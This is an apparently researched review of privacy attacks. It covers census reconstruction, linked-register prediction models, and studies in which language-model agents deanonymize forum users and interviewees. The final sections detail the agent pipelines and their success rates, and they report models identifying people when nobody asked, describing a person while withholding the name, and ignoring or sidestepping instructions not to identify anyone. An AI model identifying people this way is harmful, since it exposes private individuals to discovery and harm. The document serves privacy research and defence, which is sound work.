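The Bureau first described the attack in presentations and court filings, and several critics responded. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) tested how many matches random guessing would produce. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, then drew random combinations of sex and age. Of these combinations, 52.6% matched someone in the block. They estimated that assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8% of the time, so about 40.9% of the random people would match a real resident on all four traits. The Bureau had reported a match rate of 46.48% for its rebuilt records.

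Their method of counting raises the match rate for random guesses. If a block has one 30-year-old woman and the random draws produce three, all three count as matches. The Bureau let each real person match only one record, and Abowd and colleagues say that ignoring this rule produces spurious match rates.

The comparison also changes in blocks with fewer than ten people, where the random draws found the right age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's records were right on all four traits just over 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper suggested that the Bureau was guessing one exact age out of the five in each age group. But that explanation assumes that the Bureau nearly always had the right sex, age group, race and ethnicity, and the two wrote that one published table gives these details with near-perfect accuracy.

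*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) describes a simpler way to infer people's race and ethnicity, using only their address. Francis assumed that each person belonged to the most common race and ethnicity in their block. These guesses covered 98% of people and were right 75% of the time. According to Francis, the Bureau's attack had the same precision but covered 85% of people and also needed their age and sex. Francis used a version of the 2010 tables that already had the Bureau's new protection, so that protection either failed as well or was never meant to stop such guesses.

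Francis concluded that it was never meant to stop them, and the Bureau agrees. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of people identified as White alone in 2020. Anyone can infer that a particular resident is probably White, whether or not she answered the census. But Francis's method does not help an attacker find the few residents who are not White. It shows that the Bureau's average success rate was a poor measure of lost privacy, but it does not change the result for the 3.4 million.

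Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would assign different identities to the records. This is a serious problem for reconstructing exact ages, as the 46.6% agreement shows. But when ages are grouped, 70% of blocks have only one reconstruction that fits.

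Two years later, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) argued in *Escalation of Commitment* that recovering the records by age group had been easy all along. They took a Manhattan block with 50 women aged 22 to 24 and worked out their race and ethnicity by subtraction. The tables show 44 White women in this age group, of whom 43 are not Hispanic, so one is White and Hispanic. No Asian resident of the block is Hispanic, so the five Asian women aren't either. The age group has two Hispanic women, so the second must be the only woman left, whose race is listed as "other". They calculated that similar arithmetic recovers everyone in 88% of inhabited blocks.

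They wanted to refute the Bureau's claim that better computers and algorithms had made its old protection unsafe. They probably succeeded, but tables are no safer if anyone can work out the records behind them by hand, without a solver.

Muralidhar and Ruggles have a better argument about names. By their count, only 17.4% of people are unique in their block by sex and age group. If a block has ten White, non-Hispanic women in the same age group, an attacker can assign their ten names to the ten records in any order, and the Bureau's method would count all ten as confirmed identifications. This is a good reason to distrust the Bureau's largest totals, such as the 208.5 million people whom the attack with the perfect list supposedly re-identified. It does not apply to the 3.4 million, which includes only people who were unique. Also, 17.4% of the population is still about 54 million people.

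They also point out that an attacker can recover only the swapped records, so swapping still protects vulnerable people. That is true of the roughly 950,000 people for whom the attacker found no matching record. But for the rest, an attacker with the swapped file itself would have been right 95.6% of the time. A reply by Bureau staff and other researchers, *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), notes that the attack made no attempt to undo the swapping. It also rejects an argument by Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer that blanked-out table cells protect people, on the grounds that the 2010 tables had none.

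### Whether anyone would bother

Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that the information is worth stealing. The census asks about age, sex, race, ethnicity, family relationships and home ownership, and much of this is available from voter or property records. Muralidhar and Ruggles add that nobody has documented a case of someone using published US census tables to identify a real person. The review article *Anonymization* describes the Bureau's test as the only documented success of this kind of reconstruction on real published statistics, and the Bureau already held the confidential answers.

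Abowd and colleagues reply that race and ethnicity were only an example. They suggest that respondents would be more concerned if an attack revealed a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more residents than a lease allows. But they did not rebuild households, so their experiment does not show that such facts can be recovered. Muralidhar and Ruggles expect that most of these facts cannot be, because the Bureau did not break down family relationships by sex, age and race in the same table, and many different households would probably fit the figures.

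Landlords may have a reason to try such attacks. In *Research highlights*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted describes research by Ryan Steed, Diana Qing and Zhiwei Steven Wu showing that attackers could use public statistics to find households in subsidised housing with more people than the rules allow. Those households could then face eviction. At a workshop on the 2020 census, the researcher danah boyd said that companies in New York City already start from census data to look for such violations, according to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Privacy Concerns* (2023).

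An attacker can also learn some facts with certainty from a smaller set of tables. A method by Terrance Liu and colleagues first lists possible facts, such as that exactly one person in a block is 70, and then uses a solver to check whether each fact holds in every set of residents that fits the tables. The method can prove something about one person even when the rest of the block remains uncertain.

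### Swapping compared with noise

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts. Abowd and colleagues ran the 2010 answers through the new system and repeated the attack on the same 3.4 million people. They also tested the attack with 5% and 50% of all households swapped. The attacker again had the perfect list.

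| Protection | Guesses made | Guesses right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95.2% |
| Test swapping, 5% of households | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97.4% |
| Test swapping, 50% of households | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 77.9% |
| The 2020 noise method | 671,000 | 147,000 | 21.8% |

Against the 2020 method, the attacker does hardly better than random guessing in proportion to the block's mix, which is right 20.2% of the time. The attacker can also make far fewer guesses, because the noise changes the number of people of each sex and age in a block. Francis had suspected that the Bureau's attack would work about as well on the new tables as on the old ones, but it worked less well on the people most at risk.

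Swapping half of all households still left the attacker right more than three times out of four, and it made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 method did. Abowd and colleagues also considered withholding risky figures, as the Bureau had done in 1980, but the 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need to draw voting districts.

The Census Bureau had already chosen the new method when it made this comparison, but it published its code along with the results. The comparison also covers only one kind of attack. Muralidhar and Ruggles think that the new tables offer neither privacy nor accuracy, and they list absurd results such as blocks with children but no adults. The Bureau itself advises against using figures for single blocks. That is a real drawback for people who study small areas, but the errors that trouble them also stopped the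 attack.

### A change of recorded sex between two censuses

Whether a child is transgender is usually much more private than their race, and comparing two censuses could reveal it, just as comparing the school and tax files revealed who had changed religion. *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth* (Flaxman and Keyes, 2025) simulates this risk for transgender children whose recorded sex differed between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. The simulation is set in Texas, whose governor had ordered the state's family services department to investigate the parents of any transgender child receiving gender-affirming medical care.

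Flaxman and Keyes (2022) simulated the children studied in *The risk of linked census data to transgender children*. They started with an artificial population based on the 2010 census and assigned some people a transgender identity. They kept the children who were seven or younger, aged them by ten years, and moved most of them to new homes. Then they simulated the sex that each family would report in 2020.

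Using only published tables, the attacker looks for a child who was the only one of a certain age, race and ethnicity in a block in 2010. The attacker then checks whether the same block in 2020 has one person of the same race and ethnicity who is ten years older but of the other sex.

The number of children at risk depends on two assumptions. Flaxman and Keyes assumed that 0.2% of the children were transgender and would have a different sex recorded in 2020. They had based the rates in their simulation on a health survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also assumed, from another government survey, that 23% would still live at the same address. Texas had 3,095,857 residents under the age of eight in 2010, so the number at risk was

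3,095,857 × 0.002 × 0.23 ≈ 1,424.

If twice as many families had stayed in the same home, twice as many children would have been at risk.

| Protection | Transgender children found | Share of the 1,424 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 657 | 46% |
| Swapping 5% of households in both censuses | 605 | 42% |
| Swapping in 2010, the noise method in 2020 | 194 | 14% |

Swapping prevented only 8% of the discoveries. Replacing it with the noise method in 2020 cut the remaining number by 68%, from 605 to 194. Flaxman and Keyes concluded that the settings the Bureau used gave the maximum achievable protection against this attack.

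The attacker would also flag many other children by mistake. In the figures Flaxman presented at the National Academies workshop in 2022, the attack flagged 70,184 children when the data had no protection, and 657 of them were transgender. With swapping, it flagged 78,031 and was right about 605. With the noise method, it flagged 36,437 and was right about 170, a figure that rose to 194 in the published paper. In every case, fewer than 1% of the flags were right. Most of the mistakes probably come from families moving. If a family with a four-year-old boy leaves the block and a family with a girl of the same age, race and ethnicity arrives, the tables look the same as if one child had been recorded first as a boy and then as a girl.

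A flag from the unprotected tables raises the chance that a child is transgender from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 107. That is weak evidence against any particular family, and the attack gives a block and an age but no name. A state agency could still use the flags as a shortlist. It would already have addresses and perhaps school records, which could supply the names and rule out many of the families that had moved.

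Flaxman listed several ways the simulation was too simple. It assumed that families all move at similar rates, that everyone reports the same race and ethnicity in both censuses, and that block boundaries stay the same. If people's answers or the boundaries changed, the attacker would miss some children and flag others wrongly. Flaxman noted that the Bureau could check the results against its confidential data. The simulation showed what an attacker could find in an artificial Texas under these assumptions, so Flaxman and Keyes went too far when they wrote in Scientific American's *How Census Data Put Trans Children at Risk* that they had shown "the risk is not theoretical".

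The simulation also included an extreme case in which the attacker has both censuses with names attached, as an official inside the Bureau might. That attacker correctly identified 6,200 transgender children, 38% of those in the simulation, and wrongly identified no one. The other 62% had the same sex recorded in both years. Moving house no longer protected anyone, because the attacker could match each child by name. There were no wrong identifications because, in the simulation, a child's recorded sex changes only if the child is transgender. On real forms, people sometimes tick the wrong box, and because the trait is so rare, an error rate of even 1 in 500 would make about half of the official's identifications wrong.

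## What models predict from linked government registers

The official in the Texas simulation could match two censuses by name and see whose recorded sex had changed. Real officials rarely publish what they could work out from the files they hold. The closest public evidence comes from researchers whom statistics offices allow to study linked registers, which are administrative data covering a whole population. These researchers train a model on people whose later outcomes they know, then test whether it can predict the same outcomes for other people, without looking up particular individuals.

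### Danish work and hospital records

In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) linked two Danish registers and trained a model called life2vec on them. One register records every taxable income a resident receives, such as a salary or pension, along with the job, industry, municipality and level of pay. The other lists hospital visits and diagnoses. The data covered 2008 to 2015, and the researchers received it without readable names, addresses or personal numbers.

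life2vec is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Transformers work on sequences of words, so the researchers turned each record into a short "sentence" in an invented language of 2,043 words. A month's pay might become four words, for banking, the town of Køge, a high income level and a manager's job. A hospital visit becomes a category of diagnosis, a type of patient and a degree of urgency. The model also receives the person's age at each event and the number of days since 1 January 2008. In date order, the sentences form a text about one person's life that can run to 2,560 words.

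The researchers first trained the model to fill in hidden words from the rest of the text. By the end it had arranged the 100 income levels in the right order, although it began with no information about what they meant. The researchers then trained it to predict who would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. They chose people aged 35 to 65, whose deaths are hard to predict, and tested the model on 100,000 people who were not in the training data.

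The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that the method identified correctly. A method that predicts everyone will live scores 50%.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 49.6% |
| Age and sex only | 55.5% |
| Logistic regression, a standard statistical model | 63.9% |
| Recurrent neural network, an older design | 77.8% |
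| life2vec | 78.8% |

Detailed records clearly help, but life2vec's transformer architecture adds less. The recurrent network, given the same sequences, came within one percentage point of life2vec. Life2vec scored 0.41 and the recurrent network 0.37 on the correlation measure the researchers prefer.

### How often the model was wrong about a person

Balanced accuracy does not give the model's precision, but the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* has enough figures to estimate it. The supplement reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

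F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Life2vec flagged about 69% of the people who died, and about 33% of the people it flagged died. These estimates are based on its balanced accuracy, its F1 of 0.443 and the share of people who died, p. Random guessing flags half of the people, so its recall is 0.5, its precision is p, and its F1 is p / (p + 0.5). The supplement lists that F1 as 0.132, so p is about 7.6%. Only one combination of precision and recall fits all three figures. The results are inexact partly because the researchers adjusted their scores for people who had emigrated or disappeared.

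People the model flagged as likely to die were about four times as likely to die as the average person in the test, but two out of three survived. The test sample was only partly random, so the share of people who died may differ in the whole age group. If only 2% of the age group died, the same error rates would mean that about one in nine flagged people died. By the same calculation, about 7% of the people flagged as likely to leave Denmark would actually leave.

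Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although the model had put them at low risk. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack. The model also performed very differently for people born in Denmark and people born abroad, possibly because the data included fewer people born abroad. The title of a 2024 paper by Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues similarly describes a Finnish model of one-year mortality as "accurate but unfair".

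The researchers also tried to predict how people had answered ten questionnaire items about extraversion, such as "I sometimes feel that I am a worthless person." This is closer to the kind of inference that worries people, because nobody had told the tax or hospital authorities the answers. But the predictions were weak. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, every score was below 0.25, and on one item life2vec did no better than chance.

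The rules on the data forbid using life2vec to make decisions about individuals, and the supplement also rules out deployment by government. Eliassi-Rad, one of the researchers, told the Santa Fe Institute that people should not use such tools to make predictions about real people, but could use them to examine how policies affect the population. These limits are legal and ethical, and a government that keeps the registers also has the names of the people in them.

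### The gain from the second register

Savcisens and colleagues did measure how much joining the files improved the model's predictions, by retraining it on parts of the data and testing each version on the same people. The table shows their scores converted to numbers per 1,000 people, about 76 of whom died, using the same calculation as before.

| Records used | Balanced accuracy | Deaths found | Survivors wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
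|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work records | 76.4% | 57 | 200 | 22% |
| Hospital records and some work records | 78.4% | 55 | 145 | 28% |
| Hospital records and all work records | 78.8% | 53 | 109 | 33% |

Adding hospital records to work records raised balanced accuracy by only 2.4 points, but it cut false flags almost in half, though the model missed about four more deaths. Adding details of a person's job and industry to a model that already had hospital records also reduced false flags.

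The researchers did not train a version on hospital records alone, so the table does not show how much a health agency would gain from obtaining the work records. It does show that work records, which few people think of as medical, contain much of the information that helps predict early death.

### Outcomes that richer data did not reveal

Savcisens and colleagues concluded that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible", in response to the more pessimistic findings of an earlier project, the Fragile Families Challenge. That project used a survey that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the late 1990s. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on each child from birth to age 9 and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*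 that the best predictions were "not very accurate" and only slightly better than those of a simple model. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method the teams used.

Three of the outcomes were yes/no events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* gives their frequency in the training data as 21% for a layoff, 23% for job training and 6% for eviction. A guess that no family would face eviction would have been right 94% of the time.

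The two projects differ too much for either to refute the other. The Danish project predicted death from register data on 2.3 million people, while the Challenge predicted outcomes such as eviction from survey data on 4,000 families. The Challenge also did not test the gain from linking, because all its data came from one study. Later work has supported its result, however. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) tested hundreds of outcomes and again found little advantage over a simple procedure. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict, and concluded that the causes may apply broadly.

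### Births in the Netherlands

PreFer is the closest thing to a fair comparison of surveys and registers. It was a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) describe its two parts in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In one, 147 researchers used a detailed survey covering people's health, values and plans for children. In the other, a smaller group used registers covering the taxes, jobs, education, benefits and housing of nearly 6 million people. This group could also check whether someone's siblings had recently had a child.

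| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The survey's lead comes partly from its higher share of births. When Sivak and colleagues matched the shares, the survey's F1 fell to 0.63. Before that adjustment, the best survey model scored 0.76, and a model that used only people's stated plans for children scored 0.64. The registers contain nothing equivalent to those stated plans.

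Both winning models scored far higher than a basic model that used facts such as age, partner and existing children, which scored 0.19 on the registers. This gap overstates the winners' advantage, because the basic model predicted a birth only when it put the chance above 50%, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave them the best F1. Estimates above 50% are rare when 15% of people have a child.

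In PreFer, Sivak and colleagues linked survey and register data by feeding the register model's predictions into the survey model, and F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68. The test group had at most 395 people, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. The researchers did not compare one register with several, so the experiment cannot show how much a tax office would gain by adding education files.

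No model could predict every birth, because chance affects how soon couples conceive, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails. Sivak and colleagues simulated these events and estimated that even a model given complete information about people's ages, partners and intentions would reach an F1 of only 0.88 to 0.96 on the registers, which is still far above 0.59. The organisers had left out prescriptions, medical treatments and healthcare costs as too sensitive, and an official with access to those files might predict births more accurately.

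### Larger models

The register teams also tried a version of life2vec and a language model trained on plain-language descriptions of people's lives. Each scored 0.57, slightly behind the winner, an ensemble of decision trees, which is a well-established method that combines many simple yes/no rules. Savcisens and colleagues had not tested life2vec against decision trees, so its lead over simpler methods may be smaller than it appears. PreFer's register model improved very little with data on more than about 100,000 people.

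The competition closed in October 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that an existing language model, adapted to a German survey of about 65,000 people, beat traditional models across 18 tasks. Users can ask it in plain language to generate a person's future events until retirement. This suggests that an organisation could build such a tool without a whole country's registers. But because the study used survey data, it did not measure what linking registers adds. Newer models may narrow the gap between 0.59 and the ceiling in PreFer, but they cannot predict the chance events that set the ceiling.

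### Forecasts for a group and for one person

The National Academies panel calls a finding about people in general a "group privacy loss", and adds that "scientific discovery" may be an equally accurate name. Models trained on registers learn patterns of this kind, which become a privacy problem when someone applies them to one person's records. Unlike Bob in the panel's example, a person in a tax or hospital register has published nothing, but an official could still run her confidential records through a model trained entirely on other people.

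PreFer shows how differently a forecast can perform for a group and for an individual. Out of 1,000 Dutch residents aged 18 to 45, about 150 had a child. The register model would predict a child for about 175 of the 1,000, of whom about 96 had one. It would wrongly predict a child for about 80 people and miss about 54 who had one, making more than 130 errors. The two kinds of error largely cancel out in the total, which is about 25 too high, and a ministry planning nurseries could correct for that.

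Someone like Nadia Clarke would have a 55% chance of having a child if flagged and about a 7% chance if not, and an employer might act on that difference.

### The case for joining files

Many useful questions can't be answered from a single file. The researchers who run FinRegistry, a collection of linked Finnish registers, report in *Data Resource Profile* that they used it to study the role of 414 diseases in childlessness. This required linked data because a hospital register records diseases but not family ties. They also examined how 2,890 health, social and family factors related to whether people had their first COVID-19 vaccination, which could help a health service find the groups it is failing to reach.

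In PreFer, linking corrected an error in survey data. The Dutch survey had lost touch with many participants, and 22% of those whose outcomes it knew had a child. Sivak and colleagues looked up the missing outcomes in the registers for participants who had agreed to linkage. This raised the number of people they could train on from 987 to 1,688 and lowered the share with a child to 15%, the same as in the whole population, so the survey alone had overstated the share by almost half. The survey was still needed to show what participants had planned, which the registers could not.

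Such work depends on matching records accurately. Jones and Ford point out in *Privacy, confidentiality and practicalities in data linkage* (2018) that British health, employment and school records each use a different number for the same person, with no common index. Strict matching rules therefore miss many true matches, while looser rules join the records of different people. A few wrong matches may barely change an average over thousands of people, but when an official checks one person, a single wrong match can attach a stranger's illness to her name.

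## Experiments in which language models identify anonymous people

The Danish and Dutch registers and the Netflix ratings were tables with a separate column for each kind of fact. Much of what others know about people also comes from ordinary text, such as forum posts, interview transcripts and letters of complaint. Older matching software could do little with such text, but language models can read it. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well the models can work out who wrote it.

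In an early experiment, described in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users. They asked for eight facts about each person, including age, income and place of residence, but did not ask for names. The clues were often indirect. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

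GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It got the place of residence right in 86% of cases, the age in 78% and the income bracket in 62.5%, although the income figure is based on only 40 people. Two of the researchers had spent a combined 112 hours over a week going through the same profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or about 4 cents per person, compared with more than $4 per person for a human reader.

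The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, without asking the Reddit users. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who could also use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from. If the readers misjudged someone's age and GPT-4 made the same mistake, GPT-4's answer counted as correct.

Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanked out places, names, dates and numbers. GPT-4 still inferred the place of residence correctly about 55% of the time, using slang and other details the tool had left in.

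### Scientists in redacted interviews

An age, a city and an occupation narrow down who someone might be, but finding their name takes more searching. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. An AI interviewer had asked the 125 scientists among the interviewees to describe a recent research project from start to finish. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) noticed that a research project can be a quasi-identifier, because few people have worked on the same one. She used an agent, a language model that can search the web and take several steps towards a goal, to look for publications that matched the scientists' descriptions.

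Of the 125 scientists, 24 had mentioned published work. The agent found the publication for six of them, and Li checked each match by hand. A paper may have several authors, so finding it does not always identify the interviewee, but some of the six had described a thesis, which has only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

The interviews contained frank remarks but no names. Someone who matched them to publications that carried the scientists' names could learn which scientist doubted their own technical skills or had criticised a colleague. They might also learn that a scientist had used AI in a way that an employer or journal forbids.

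Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their interviews and had been free to leave out identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li pointed out that the script for the general workforce included a promise that participants' answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

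### From a forum account to a name

Li had only 24 interviews and could not confirm the matches. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with known answers in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from what the users had written. An agent then received a description of each person and searched the web for their identity.

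The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for about a quarter. Its recall was 67% and its precision was 90% (226 of 251). Each attempt cost $1 to $4, which works out to $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

That test depended on a commercial search engine, which made it hard to tell how much the model itself had contributed. For a more controlled comparison, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their method has four stages:

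1. **Extract.** A model summarises what each person's posts reveal about them.
2. **Search.** Software converts the summaries into numbers that are close together when the summaries have similar meanings, and picks the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A model compares those accounts with the profile and picks one or none. A stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The model gives its confidence in each match, and the researchers discard matches below a cut-off. A higher cut-off leaves fewer matches, but more of them are right.

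For comparison, the researchers adapted the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on the Netflix ratings. The table shows how many of the 987 people each method found at 90% and 99% precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 45.1% |

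At 99% precision, the older method identified one person and the full method identified about 445. The search stage was good at finding similar accounts but poor at picking out the one that belonged to the person, and the reasoning stage made up for that.

The Netflix method is a weak comparison here because it was designed for film ratings, not careers. Lermen and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on film discussions. They split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and smaller ones, and tried to match the two halves using only the films people had mentioned and their opinions of them. At 99% precision, the older method matched none of the users and the language models matched 2.8%. Among people who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places, the language models matched 17%. Career histories probably gave much better results because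 they are more distinctive than a few opinions about films.

The method also remained effective as the number of candidates grew, although such techniques often fail with more candidates. At 90% precision, it found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate that it would find about 45% among a million, but they have not tested this.

### Why the test accounts were easier than real ones

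People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so they may mention their employer, university or home town. The researchers left such details in because none of them identifies a person on its own. Someone with a secret account would probably be more careful about mentioning them.

The researchers also tested the agent on two smaller groups. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit whose usernames had revealed their real names, and was wrong about five. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn profiles for career advice, it correctly identified nine and was wrong about one. Many of the second group's comments were general talk about software engineering once the researchers had removed the direct identifiers.

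Lermen and colleagues accept that their method's recall would probably be lower for ordinary users, but they expect its precision to carry over because they see no reason for a well-calibrated method to guess wrongly more often on an average profile. However, precision could fall because everyone in the main tests had a match to find. If only one person in 100 had a match, a method with 99% precision in those tests could be wrong in more than half its guesses, just as most flags for a rare trait are wrong.

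Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to rejoin them. They included 5,000 people who had no later part to find. They estimated from the results that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a cautious attacker could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. Among a million people, the attacker would find 9 of the 100 matches and make one mistake. A test with 5,000 unmatched people cannot measure an error rate that low, so the 9% is largely conjecture.

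For ethical reasons, Lermen and his colleagues did not try to identify anyone who was really anonymous on Hacker News or Reddit. Lermen notes in a blog post, also called *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, that the results would also have been hard to score because nobody could confirm that the agent had found the right person. The closest they came was with the Anthropic interviews, where their agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11. Two of the 11 did not fit what the scientists had said, which left nine plausible matches.

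### Whether only the cost has changed

According to Lermen and colleagues, language models threaten anonymity mainly because they make it cheaper to identify people. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, but few people are worth an investigator's time. If an investigator earning $20 an hour needed three hours per account, investigating 10,000 accounts would cost $600,000. At $1 to $4 per account, an agent would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

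Staab and colleagues timed the human readers, so their figures support this view. Lermen and colleagues did not time people, so their statement that the agent does in minutes what could take a person hours is an estimate. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does the reverse task. It starts with a few known details, typically a name and an affiliation, and compiles a profile from public sources. It took less than ten minutes and $3 per person, more than 90% of the facts it reported were accurate, and it did better than human analysts.

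Newer models can probably identify people from their writing in ways that no investigator could. A researcher might recognise a close colleague's style, but hardly the styles of thousands of strangers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without letting them search the web or choose from a list. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments that very active Reddit users had posted after its training data ended.

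This ability depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. For prolific writers, the model already contains the auxiliary data needed to identify them, and deleting old posts does not change a model that has already been trained on them. People who have published little are much safer from this method, although an agent that can search might still find them through their employer or hobbies.

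### Interviews with known answers

To test agents on interviews, researchers need transcripts whose speakers they can name, so Wen and Li (2026) made their own for *AgentDoxx*. They chose 822 people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit, mostly under their own names or with links to their own websites, and collected facts from the linked pages. A model used these facts to write an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work, and the researchers then removed direct identifiers. Thirty people who judged a mixture of these and real Anthropic interviews correctly distinguished the two kinds 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

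Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring the requests. Wen and Li did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or other models of its generation, so the best result today may be higher.

Without web search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named between 15% and 28% of the people. When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash could search, in about half of their successes they looked up the right name before any page had shown it to them, using the web to check a guess from memory. Blocking searches would therefore stop only some identifications of people who are already well known online.

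For the other successes, the hard part was finding the right page. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best searcher found the name for only 53% of the interviews. Better search tools could therefore raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same.

The models' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which answers were right. The six strongest combinations with web search were right on 18% to 45% of all the names they suggested, but on 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence. An attacker could discard the rest and have a short, mostly accurate list. Wrong answers can still harm people. When a model had seen the right name in its results but chose another answer, about four times out of five it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview.

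### Masking the text and instructing the model

Wen and Li then tried several ways of protecting 143 of the interviews. They picked only interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person, so the average success rate began at 75%, compared with 48% for the full set. The table gives the share of people named correctly.

| Protection | Average of 12 combinations | Most successful combination |
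|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names and other standard identifiers | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking them and rewording the text | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instructing the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 58.0% |

Masking did little to prevent identification because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and the years it lasted. False details worked better, but several models flagged that the details contradicted each other, attributed this to transcription errors, and still gave the right name.

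More thorough rewriting may help. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) used 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had apparently traced to a person or a small group. After standard masking, three attacking models still found between 26 and 40 of the 53. When a language model instead searched for identifying details and rewrote them, the attackers found between zero and seven. The rewritten interviews kept about three quarters of the information the researchers counted as useful. The attackers were GPT-5.1 and two smaller models, so stronger ones might find more people.

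The instruction not to identify anyone lowered the average most, but its effect varied by model. Llama 4 Maverick named somebody in 139 of the 143 interviews despite the instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra, set to reason at length, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never named the right person.

A model that withholds a name may still have found it. Across all the models, 989 of the 1,716 attempts ended without a name, and in 37% of those the person's name had appeared in the search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches found the person in 62% of the interviews. In 58% of the attempts that ended without a name, the model still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to look them up. One answer withheld a research fellow's name but gave their field and two institutions.

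With the instruction, the models searched less, or less successfully, and the right name appeared in their results in 44% of attempts, down from 77%. But anyone with access to the search records can still see those names, so checking a model's answers is not enough to find out whether it has identified someone. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes identify people even when nobody has asked for a name.

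An attacker would also have no reason to give a model this instruction. The model's provider could impose it, but not on someone running an open-weight model. Lermen adds that refusals are hard to enforce because each step, such as summarising a profile or ranking candidates, looks like ordinary work.

### Why the rate was much lower for real interviews

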